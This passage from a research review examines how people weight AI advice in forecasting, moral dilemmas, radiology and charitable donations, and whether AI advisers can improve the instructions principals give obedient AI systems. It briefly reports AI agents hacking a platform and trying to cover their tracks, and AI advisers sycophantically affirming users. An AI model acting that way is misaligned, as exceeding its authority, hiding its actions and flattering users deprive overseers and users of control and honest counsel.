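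Participants also often went without the personal AI's advice when getting it took effort. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds, and in 25% when the code had ten characters. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code. Advice that people have to fetch therefore influences them less than the weight they give to advice already on their screen would suggest.

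An adviser who expects people to consult another AI may exaggerate to offset the other AI's advice. Suppose the right forecast is 500 and the personal AI will forecast 560. The company AI can forecast 440, so that the two average 500. Someone whose first forecast was 430 and who uses the weights above will answer about 470. If the same person never opens the personal AI and gives the company AI a weight of 0.65, the answer will be about 437, instead of the 476 it would have been if the company AI had forecast 500. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this kind of exaggeration when both AIs' advice was visible. The average error was lower with exaggeration (24.9, compared with 30.3 without it), but the difference could be due to chance.

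### Advice that comes with reasons

When advice comes with reasons, people should give it more weight if the argument is sound, since that is evidence the advice is right, and less if the argument is bad. The average weight they give advice need not change. But if people discount ordinary advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, good reasons should lead them to use it more.

Experiments on moral advice have not found that increase. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Justification optional*, 1,269 people accepted ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when they believed that the advice came from a human. *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, suggests that people use advice as an easy way to escape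 a dilemma.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle at the agreed price after finding a buyer who would pay $100 more. All the advice was written by GPT-4o, which other models have since surpassed. In the first study, 189 people read advice attributed to either GPT-4o or a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 versus 51 out of 100), but both sources influenced their answers about equally. Wolff, in a dissertation, likewise found no meaningful difference between AI and human moral advisers across four studies. People's ratings of how helpful the advice was did predict whether they changed their decisions.

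The second study by Landes and colleagues tested whether an AI's record affects how much people use its advice. Its 490 participants first asked a chatbot about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless answers. When one person asked about teammates who were not doing their share, it suggested interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated this version's advice at −33 and the good version's at 38. Both versions then gave the same advice about the laptop or a used car, and the two groups changed their answers by about the same amount. By contrast, people in judge-advisor experiments usually give less weight to advisers with poor records.

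In the third study, the chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. People therefore do not adopt whatever a chatbot recommends, though they seem to check whether an answer looks acceptable.

This behavior is more reasonable than it may seem. Most people can work out for themselves why they should keep a promise to an uncle, so a chatbot adds little by repeating the arguments. Advice given without a reason is also less suspect than advice given with an absurd one. Reasons might matter more on factual questions, where they can contain information the decision-maker lacks. These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so the studies can show how far people moved but not whether they moved too far.

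### Fluency and perceived accuracy

A person who knows little about a subject often hesitates or gives a vague answer, but a language model can explain a wrong answer clearly and in detail. Fluency alone is therefore not a reason to give a model's advice more weight. Expressions of doubt are a reason to give it less weight, if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's accuracy from its explanations. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three are now well behind the best models.

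The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer and which users normally do not see. There were two gaps:

- **Calibration.** On the multiple-choice questions, people thought the models were more accurate than they were. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the questions in the set and PaLM2 on 50%.
- **Discrimination.** Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

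Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People were less confident when the model wrote that it was "not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's, and they came closer to matching the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

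The calibration gap may partly reflect the choice of questions. The study deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so people who expected a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated it. A more accurate model could also shrink this gap even if users' confidence in it stayed the same. The discrimination gap may last longer, because a model that is rarely wrong can still explain its mistakes as fluently as its correct answers.

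Overestimating a model's accuracy does not always lead to over-reliance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They overestimated the model, but most had no better answer of their own. Warning them about its errors would improve their decisions only if they could look up the answer or ask someone else.

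Attitudes to AI can matter more when people have useful knowledge. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-made, with guidance labelled as coming from AI or humans. The guidance was right only half the time, so following it was no better than guessing. Among people given AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from AI-made ones. Trust in humans made no such difference among people given human guidance.

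### Trusted advice that did not change donations

Decision-makers can test advice against information that only they have if the adviser answers their objections. A good answer should increase the weight they give the advice, and an evasive one should reduce it. But if the adviser gives way merely because someone objected, its new view is not independent evidence that the objection was right. Language models can give way like this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a human or a model argued with participants. The researchers removed six questions on which the model had conceded most often.

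*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live conversations with a chatbot and with another person. Participants decided how to divide a £97 prize from a real lottery between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the conversation. The researchers truthfully told them which kind of adviser they had.

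| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Words the adviser wrote | 525 | 65 | – |
| Average suggestion, if the adviser named an amount | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average final donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

People rated the AI's advice far above the human advice, and those with the AI said the advice had changed their minds more (2.92 against 2.43). But none of the differences in donations was statistically significant, including the difference in final donations between people with the AI and people with human advisers who had started from the same amount.

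The donations may have been similar because the two kinds of adviser suggested almost the same amount and people followed both equally, so the similarity does not prove that people ignored the AI. When the researchers asked the model for a decision without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It suggested much less in conversation, which Maier and colleagues attribute to the model accommodating the user's perspective.

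Opposite changes in different people can also cancel out in the average. The experiment could have missed a modest effect too, since its results are compatible with the AI having reduced donations by as much as about £10 compared with no advice. The human advisers were also a weak comparison, because they were strangers who wrote little, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human.

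An AI can also influence more than the final decision. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) examined advice that people wrote about a dilemma after discussing it with a language model. Each person's text resembled the messages the model had sent them more than those it had sent someone else about the same dilemma. People had picked up some of the model's words and ideas, which weight of advice would not measure.

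### AI that agrees with its user

Agreement from an adviser that tends to agree with everyone deserves less weight than agreement from an independent adviser, but its disagreement deserves just as much. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the person's chance of being right rises to 86%. If the adviser instead agrees automatically half the time and judges independently otherwise, its agreement raises the chance only to 69%. Disagreement from either adviser lowers the chance from 60% to 27%, because the second adviser disagrees only when it has judged independently.

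In the donation study, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the user was doing or planned to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. None of the AI advisers openly challenged the user, and only 3% of the humans did. People who thought their adviser agreed with them more also thought it was less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human. If it was an AI, they also rated its advice slightly higher.

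This is evidence that agreement increases stated trust, but not that it increases reliance. People who saw the AI as more agreeable did not report that it had changed their minds more, which makes sense because an adviser who agrees with someone gives them little reason to change their mind. Agreement could still make people more confident, as it did in the judge-advisor experiments by Soll and colleagues. Participants who talked to the AI were on average 82.7% confident in their decision, compared with 78.7% for those without an adviser, but this difference could be due to chance.

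Agreeable advice may influence people most when it gives them an excuse. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people followed AI-written advice when it encouraged dishonesty but not when it encouraged honesty, and they responded to human advice the same way. AI advice may therefore have more influence when it supports what the user already wants to do than when it opposes it.

#### Personalised advice

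An AI can adapt to a user without agreeing with them. People should give more weight to advice that takes account of their circumstances only if those details make it more accurate, not if the AI uses them just to sound familiar.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another used a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. At the end of the first day, people with either personalised version reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people with the third, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found it intrusive when the chatbot seemed to know them. This can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had no earlier conversations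 to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalise its answers may have been enough to put people off.

Participants in all three groups reported becoming more willing to take advice over the five days. To measure reliance more directly, the researchers ended with a task in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Personalisation did not significantly change how many impossible suggestions people accepted. People whose chatbot had memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory, and accepting a plausible suggestion is not over-reliance.

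#### Agreement on values and on decisions

People sometimes prefer an AI that recommends against the option they favour. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure 121 people's values and infer which option they would favour in eight everyday dilemmas. Participants then chose among three AI advisers. One shared their values and recommended that option, another recommended it for reasons they valued less, and the third appealed to their values but recommended the opposite. They chose the third most often, in 40% of cases.

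This preference weakened when the AI would act on participants' behalf. They then rejected all three advisers 38% of the time, compared with 12% when they only had to consult one. These were hypothetical choices of adviser, so they do not show how much weight people would have given the advice. Some participants may also have favoured a different option from the one the questionnaire implied, in which case the adviser that seemed to challenge them agreed with them.

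## When advice makes judgments better or worse in practice

Measuring how well people use advice takes three figures: their average error before the advice, their error after it, and the error they would have had with the best weights. Together, these give the share of the possible gain that people captured:

share captured = (error before − error after) / (error before − error with the best weights)

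In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie experiment, students who knew the name of the food were off by 91.2 calories on average before they saw five other people's estimates, and by 76.2 afterwards. The plain average of all six estimates was off by only 55.2. If equal weights stand in for the best ones, the students reduced their error by 15 calories out of a possible 36, or 42%. Even with six estimates available, they did slightly worse than the average of two randomly drawn estimates, which was off by 74.1.

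The share of the possible gain that people capture varies widely between tasks. By the same calculation, participants in the seven-adviser experiment by Zonca and colleagues captured about two-thirds, while radiologists who saw an AI's predictions captured almost none.

### Useless advice

Advice that contains no information should get a weight of 0, but people find it hard to ignore. In a dissertation on the overuse of invalid advice, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, Schultze (2010) told participants that some of the advice was random numbers from a computer, and they still did not discount it completely. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which people moved towards advice they had been told was useless. The shift remained after the researchers controlled for how much people intended to use the advice.

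They attribute this to anchoring on the advice rather than on the decision-maker's own first answer. Someone who sees the number 900 next to a question about a distance may think of reasons the distance could be long, even if the number is random. The effect was equally strong for good and bad advice. If anchoring explains it, part of the weight people give to good advice is also unintentional, and they deliberately rely on it even less than the measured weight of advice suggests.

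Useless advice poses little danger if it falls within a plausible range, but it can do real damage if it is absurdly far off. In the rainfall task by Schultze and Chen, students gave a weight of 0.08 to estimates they knew were random guesses. If errors are independent and unbiased, a weight this small makes the final judgment worse only when the advice's typical error is more than about five times the decision-maker's. Advice with ten times the decision-maker's typical error would raise that error by 22%.

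### Knowing something the algorithm does not

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 sandwiches every day. On an ordinary day, the manager guesses 80 and the shop sells 100. On another day, she knows about a street festival that is missing from the algorithm's data, so she guesses 160, and the shop sells 160. If she always takes the midpoint between her guess and the algorithm's forecast, she predicts 90 and 130, and is off by 10 and 30. She would have been right both times if she had used the algorithm's forecast on the ordinary day and her own guess on the day of the festival.

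In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) had online participants forecast demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's forecasts. Participants tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, whether or not they had valuable information of their own, a habit the researchers call "naïve advice-weighting". Participants followed the algorithm too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

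An average weight can't reveal this mistake. The manager gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5 on both days, which equals the average of the ideal weights, 1 and 0, so by that measure she seems to use it perfectly.

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which information the algorithm used, but not how it worked, and prediction error fell by 25%. A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast, which reduced error by 34%. This last method protects people from a bad forecast when they know what information it is missing. If the algorithm is wrong for any other reason, they will repeat its mistake.

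*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a mathematical argument for a similar approach: asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have. It proves that, if people make random errors, this produces more accurate predictions than asking for their own forecast. People who make a complete forecast have to reanalyze data the algorithm has already used, and they add errors in the process. The shop manager would answer "0" on the ordinary day and "60 more" on the day of the festival.

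### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

Radiologists have information that an AI may lack, such as a patient's symptoms, but much of their information overlaps with the AI's because both use the same X-ray. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists combine their own information with an AI's predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The experiment varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history and the predictions of CheXpert, an AI from 2019 that uses only the X-ray.

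Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists. "Error" here means a difference from that opinion, which may itself be wrong.

Most of the radiologists read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to limit the effect of memory. A further 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

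The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and the best combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88. Seeing the prediction brought radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not significantly reduce their average error. Seeing the clinical history reduced that error by 4%.

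AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a probability near zero, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Their accuracy also improved when they had been unsure, but fell when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

#### Two errors that work together

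Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to find out why. In the model, someone who combines the evidence correctly gives each source a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction 0.26. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make radiologists less accurate, because a small move in the right direction still brings them closer to the right answer. But ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 5%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is above the usual rate, the AI's estimate looks like evidence of disease, and a radiologist with the fitted weights would raise their own to about 10%. But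 if the AI's estimate reflects a faint shadow that the radiologist has already examined and explained, the radiologist has no reason to raise theirs.

The table shows how often this matters. It groups radiologists' assessments by what happens if they treat the AI's prediction as independent. Negative numbers mean that error fell.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Change if they had combined the evidence correctly |
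|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by the rows' shares, the average error barely changed, though it could have fallen by about 0.08 from about 0.22. That possible reduction probably overstates what the AI could have added, because the benchmark also corrects radiologists' own badly calibrated probabilities. The increase in score from 0.85 to 0.88 suggests a more modest benefit over using the AI alone.

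*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a general model. The benefit of an AI in this model depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has, so an AI can be more accurate than the person and still add little information.

### Seeing the advice before forming an opinion

One remedy is to wait for the advice before forming a judgment. In the calorie experiment, the "blindfolded" students, who did not know which food they were judging, finished with an average error of 66.0 calories. Measured from the same starting error of 91.2, this was about 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 42% for the other students. The errors were almost the same in a second study (66.1 for blindfolded students and 76.0 for the others).

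The students did not notice the benefit. In the first study, blindfolded students thought they had a 47% chance of being close to the right answer. Students who knew the food were less accurate but thought they had a 56% chance. People may therefore be reluctant to adopt the method.

Blindfolding probably increases the harm from bad advice, though these studies didn't test this. Someone who knows that the food is an orange can reject an estimate of 900 calories. Someone who sees only the letter D can only compare the estimate with the others in the list, and so can't tell if all six are too high. The method worked here because the advisers were randomly chosen people who had seen the food's name and were about as accurate as the students.

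### Accuracy records and training

In the seven-adviser experiment, people who knew both sides' accuracy did not come significantly closer to the best weights, although seeing an adviser's record should help people weigh the advice better.

A decision-maker who knows an adviser's overall record still has to judge whether a particular answer is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten sets of yes-or-no decisions in which people could use an AI's advice, from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. In about 21% of all cases, people disagreed with the AI when it was right, and in about 13% they disagreed when it was wrong. Suppose an impressive record leads people to adopt the AI's answer in an extra tenth of each kind of disagreement. They would gain 2.1 percentage points of accuracy from the correct advice and lose 1.3 to the incorrect advice,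 making them more accurate overall even though bad advice would do more harm.

Experience with an adviser isn't a reliable substitute for a record of the adviser's accuracy. In research described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people encountered each adviser several times but still overestimated the advisers' expertise and followed their advice too much. Computer models of people's beliefs suggested that this happened only when people both started with high expectations and then gave more weight to evidence that confirmed them.

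Before they started, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. They also knew that the AI used only the X-ray. Only 16% thought it was inaccurate, yet the radiologists gave it too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. A short introduction was not enough to prevent these errors, but the experiment can't show whether it helped, because every radiologist received it.

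Telling people what information an algorithm uses worked much better in the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. This may be because a shop manager can easily separate a festival from past sales data. A radiologist's impression of an X-ray is harder to divide into what the AI has already used and what it has missed.

Advice can also train people to make better first estimates on later questions of the same kind. Schultze and colleagues tested this in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*. In the first of three experiments, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals with the same adviser throughout, a new adviser for each question, or no adviser. Someone whose estimates are repeatedly higher than the advice can learn to guess lower. Across the experiments, people's first estimates improved in this way, particularly when the advice was good. Comparing only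 the first and final answers to the same question misses this benefit. However, a consistently biased adviser could teach people the same bias, which would continue to harm their estimates after the advice stopped.

### Letting a fixed rule decide

Organisations can also use a fixed rule instead of asking people to decide how much weight to give an AI. The simplest rule is to divide the cases between people and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the AI should handle many X-rays alone, especially when its prediction is close to zero, and that radiologists should handle most of the others without seeing the prediction. If missing an abnormality is harmful enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases. This division would reduce both errors and the time radiologists spend, but nobody would check the cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

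*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about fact-checking. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. People responded too little to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they underrated the AI.

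#### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues tested a rule called a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge every case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree by combining existing judgments from the ten sets of decisions, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and 4.45 on average. The table shows how often each method was right when the first person and the AI disagreed.

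| Method | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's advice and decides | 34% | 80% |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

The tree works because people who have already formed an opinion rarely change it, even when the AI is right. A second person has no earlier answer to defend. But when the AI was wrong, the tree's accuracy was about 12 points lower than that of people with AI advice, and 17 points lower than that of people working alone. People and AI often make the same mistakes, so the second person frequently confirmed the error. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

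The comparison favours the tree because the tree can draw on a second person, while the person with AI advice decides alone. The tree needed that second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for this role. Pairing low performers with a high-performing tiebreaker gave accuracy 17 points higher than giving them AI advice, while pairing them with another low performer gave accuracy 1 point lower.

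The tree is not always better than simply adopting the AI's answer. In the ten sets of decisions taken together, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, and the tiebreaker chose the right answer about equally often. If everyone's errors are independent and the two people are equally accurate, the tree beats the AI alone only when:

AI's odds of being right < (person's odds of being right)²

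Someone who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the square of that is 5.44. The tree then helps only if the AI's odds are below 5.44, which means the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. For people who are right 60% of the time, the limit is 69%. In one of the ten sets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Under the same assumptions, the tree would be right about 70% of the time, far less often than the AI alone.

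Explanations didn't reliably make ordinary AI advice as good as the tree. In 16 further comparisons, people saw explanations such as highlighted words, usually with the AI's answer. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. The three in which it was worse all involved the hotel reviews, where a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

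## What the findings predict for people who consult a capable AI and then instruct an obedient one

An AI system that does exactly what people tell it will carry out their bad instructions as well as their good ones. One proposed remedy is to give the people who write the instructions an AI adviser. If the adviser improves their judgment, their instructions should improve, and so should the obedient system's actions. Judge-advisor research can test one step of this argument by measuring how far people follow good advice.

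### The case for AI advisers

Forethought's *Design Sketches* proposes AI tools to support human decisions, starting from the premise that people decide less well than they could. For instance, decision-makers often know less than they could because learning takes effort and attention is scarce. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue for speeding up AI tools that improve people's knowledge and help them coordinate, since these could help humanity deal with threats to its survival.

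Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* makes a similar case, and his *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* takes it further. He imagines AI systems that analyse policies, run simulations and advise decision-makers across society. Trustworthy advisers would warn people if an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build increasingly capable successors, was likely to be dangerous. People could then coordinate their response.

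Goldhaber also lists risks. AI developers have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks in the advice their systems give, and many groups will call their AI truthful whether or not it is. Relying on advisers could gradually take power away from people, and good advisers might take too long to build. The research on advice adds the risk that people keep their power but underuse a good adviser.

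Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released in September 2026, is a recent design for the obedient AI in this arrangement. It would require Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use the code to train its models. The 37-page draft should guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It fits Microsoft AI's stated goal, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, of advanced AI that serves people and works within limits.

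The draft responds to AI systems that go beyond what people asked for. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the discussion urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to cover their tracks. A system that accepts correction is easier to stop in a case like that, though it could accept shutdown and still refuse a harmful instruction.

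The ability to correct a mistaken instruction helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A decision-maker who has just overruled an adviser presumably believes the adviser was wrong, so has little reason to stop the system.

### Four premises

For an AI adviser to make an obedient system safer, four things have to be true:

1. The adviser is more accurate than the principal on the questions that the principal asks.
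2. The principal consults it before giving the instruction.
3. The principal gives the advice enough weight.
4. The instruction says what the principal decided.

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that AI advice can help. It found that language-model assistants made people's forecasts more accurate. The study used one assistant designed to give high-quality advice and another designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). People may still have discounted the advice heavily, because moving even a small part of the way towards good advice improves accuracy.

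Principals may consult the adviser less often than its accuracy justifies. In Liu and Sinchaisri's simulation, having to type a short code to get an AI's advice stopped people from getting it in about half of rounds. Secrecy rules or a full diary could have the same effect on a minister.

Judge-advisor experiments end with the final judgment, so they provide almost no evidence on whether instructions match decisions. A principal still has to put that judgment into words, often through staff, and an obedient system will act on those words.

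### A yes-or-no decision

Suppose a principal answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. The AI adviser is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the principal follows the adviser in 45% of cases, chosen at random. The table shows what happens over 1,000 decisions.

| First opinions | Decisions | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 665 | 665 |
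| Only the adviser right | 285 | 128 |
| Only the principal right | 35 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 812 |

The principal is now right about 81% of the time, which is 11 points better than before and 14 points worse than the adviser. The obedient system also carries out the 188 wrong decisions. In 157 of these (84%), the adviser had given the right answer and the principal had rejected it.

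A short formula gives the same result:

final accuracy = principal's accuracy + share of disagreements followed × (adviser's accuracy − principal's accuracy)

Here that is 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.25, or 0.81. If the principal picks at random which disagreements to settle in the adviser's favor, the formula holds even when their errors are not independent. Correlated errors make disagreements rarer, but the share of cases where only the adviser is right still exceeds the share where only the principal is right by the difference in their accuracy.

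By the same formula, a perfect adviser would raise the principal's accuracy only to 83.5% if the principal still followed it in 45% of disagreements. The principal would do equally well by keeping the original adviser and following it in 54% of disagreements.

The 45% is an assumption, and real rates vary. In the ten sets of decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. With those rates, the principal would be right 79% of the time. *Frontal cortex electrophysiology in reward- and punishment-related feedback processing* found a higher rate: its 21 participants followed advice from a supposed expert in 76% of trials and from a supposed novice in 33%. A principal who followed the AI in 76% of disagreements would be right 89% of the time, but the experiment's 76% covers all trials,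 including any in which people would have made the same choice without advice.

Failures of the other premises reduce the benefit further:

| What the principal does | Correct instructions |
|---|---|
| Decides alone | 70% |
| Always consults, and follows the adviser in 45% of disagreements | 81% |
| Consults on half of the questions, and follows it in 45% of disagreements | 76% |
| The same, but one instruction in 20 says the opposite of the decision | 73% |
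| Always consults and always follows | 95% |

Errors also accumulate when a plan depends on several decisions. If a plan needs ten correct answers in a row, a principal who decides alone completes it 3% of the time. A principal who follows the adviser in 45% of disagreements completes it 13% of the time, and one who always follows the adviser would complete it 60% of the time.

An obedient system could object once before it acts. If the objection changed the principal's mind in 45% of the remaining disagreements, accuracy would rise from 81% to 87%. The 45% rate is probably optimistic, because the principal has already considered the advice and rejected it.

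#### When to overrule the adviser

The principal in the example should overrule the adviser only when the principal is more than 95% sure of an answer and that confidence is justified. Across all their disagreements, the adviser is right 89% of the time.

People find this rule hard to apply. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), an account of the seven-adviser experiment, compares participants to someone who admits that an adviser generally knows more but keeps treating the current case as an exception. Zonca and colleagues also found that how well people used advice depended on how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. A principal who knows when they are likely to be wrong may therefore get more from an adviser than an equally able principal who is less self-aware.

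### Five predictions

These findings lead to five predictions about principals. In the table, "strong" means that many experiments by different teams agree, "moderate" means that the experiments are good but few or leave gaps, and "weak" means that the evidence is limited, indirect or conflicting.

| Prediction | Evidence from experiments on advice in general | Evidence that it applies to principals with AI advisers |
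|---|---|---|
| Principals will move only part of the way towards the advice | Strong | Moderate |
| They will waste the most accuracy with the best advisers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Powerful and expert principals will discount advice more heavily | Moderate for power, weak for expertise | Weak |
| Committees will resist outside advice | Strong for pairs, weak for larger groups | Weak |
| Principals will consult for comfort or for cover | Moderate for comfort, weak for cover | Weak |

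The grades in the last column are lower because a principal's situation differs from an experiment in ways that could raise or lower the weight given to advice. An average weight of 0.39 is therefore not a forecast of what a minister will do. A principal can question an AI for an hour, whereas most participants saw a number with no explanation. A principal also has more to lose from a mistake, which may encourage more careful use of advice. But unlike students estimating distances, a principal usually has a public position to defend, staff who share it and years of experience to draw on.

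People discount advice across many tasks, even when they can see that the adviser is as well informed as they are. They often give AI advice more weight than they give advice on average. The British doctors and the students in Osaka gave it slightly more than half the weight, which is about right for an adviser as accurate as they are but too low for one that is much more accurate. The radiologists gave a more accurate AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

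**People will waste the most accuracy with the best advisers, unless they follow advisers much more closely as they get better.** Suppose the principal in the example had an adviser who was right 80% of the time. Following it in 45% of disagreements would waste 5.5 points of accuracy, compared with almost 14 points for the adviser who is right 95% of the time. To waste only 5.5 points with the better adviser, the principal would have to follow it in 78% of disagreements. Participants in the seven-adviser experiment did not adjust nearly enough to avoid the larger loss. The principal would still be more accurate with the better adviser.

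Feeling powerful made people take less advice in experiments, but the link almost disappeared among people at work. There are also doubts about the data behind the claim that powerful people ignore even experts. The national security professionals heavily discounted advice, while the doctors did not. It would be unwise to assume that every senior official will ignore an AI, or that none will.

**Committees.** Pairs give advice less weight than individuals do, which is reasonable if their members think independently. Results differ between the experiments on reoffending and on logic puzzles on whether groups rely on AI more than individuals do, perhaps because it matters whether a group has reached agreement before it consults the AI. A cabinet that has already agreed on a policy has a decision to defend, while a divided one may use the AI to settle the argument. If so, the same committee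 could defer to an AI on some decisions and ignore it on others.

Jaquiery and Yeung found that people largely stopped preferring advisers who agreed with them once they learned the right answers. But principals learn the results of many large decisions years later or never, and they often have a political or personal stake in one answer. If the adviser in the yes-or-no example automatically endorsed the principal's view half the time, accuracy would fall from 81% to 76%, because half of the useful disagreements would disappear.

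There is much less evidence that principals seek advice as cover against blame. Even if they do, that would explain only why they ask, and does not imply that they will discount the advice.

### If people follow AI too closely

Principals may use a fluent AI's advice too much, rather than too little as the predictions so far assume. Longer explanations make people more confident in a language model's answers whether or not the answers are right.

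Whether this is harmful depends on whether the adviser or the principal is more accurate. In the yes-or-no example, more deference always helps because the adviser is right more often. If the adviser were right only 60% of the time, following it in 45% of disagreements would reduce the principal's accuracy from 70% to 65.5%, and following it in 90% would reduce accuracy to 61%.

An AI's overall record can hide this danger. Suppose 80% of questions are of familiar kinds, and the AI gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the unfamiliar ones. The principal gets 70% of each right.

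| How the principal uses the AI | Correct instructions |
|---|---|
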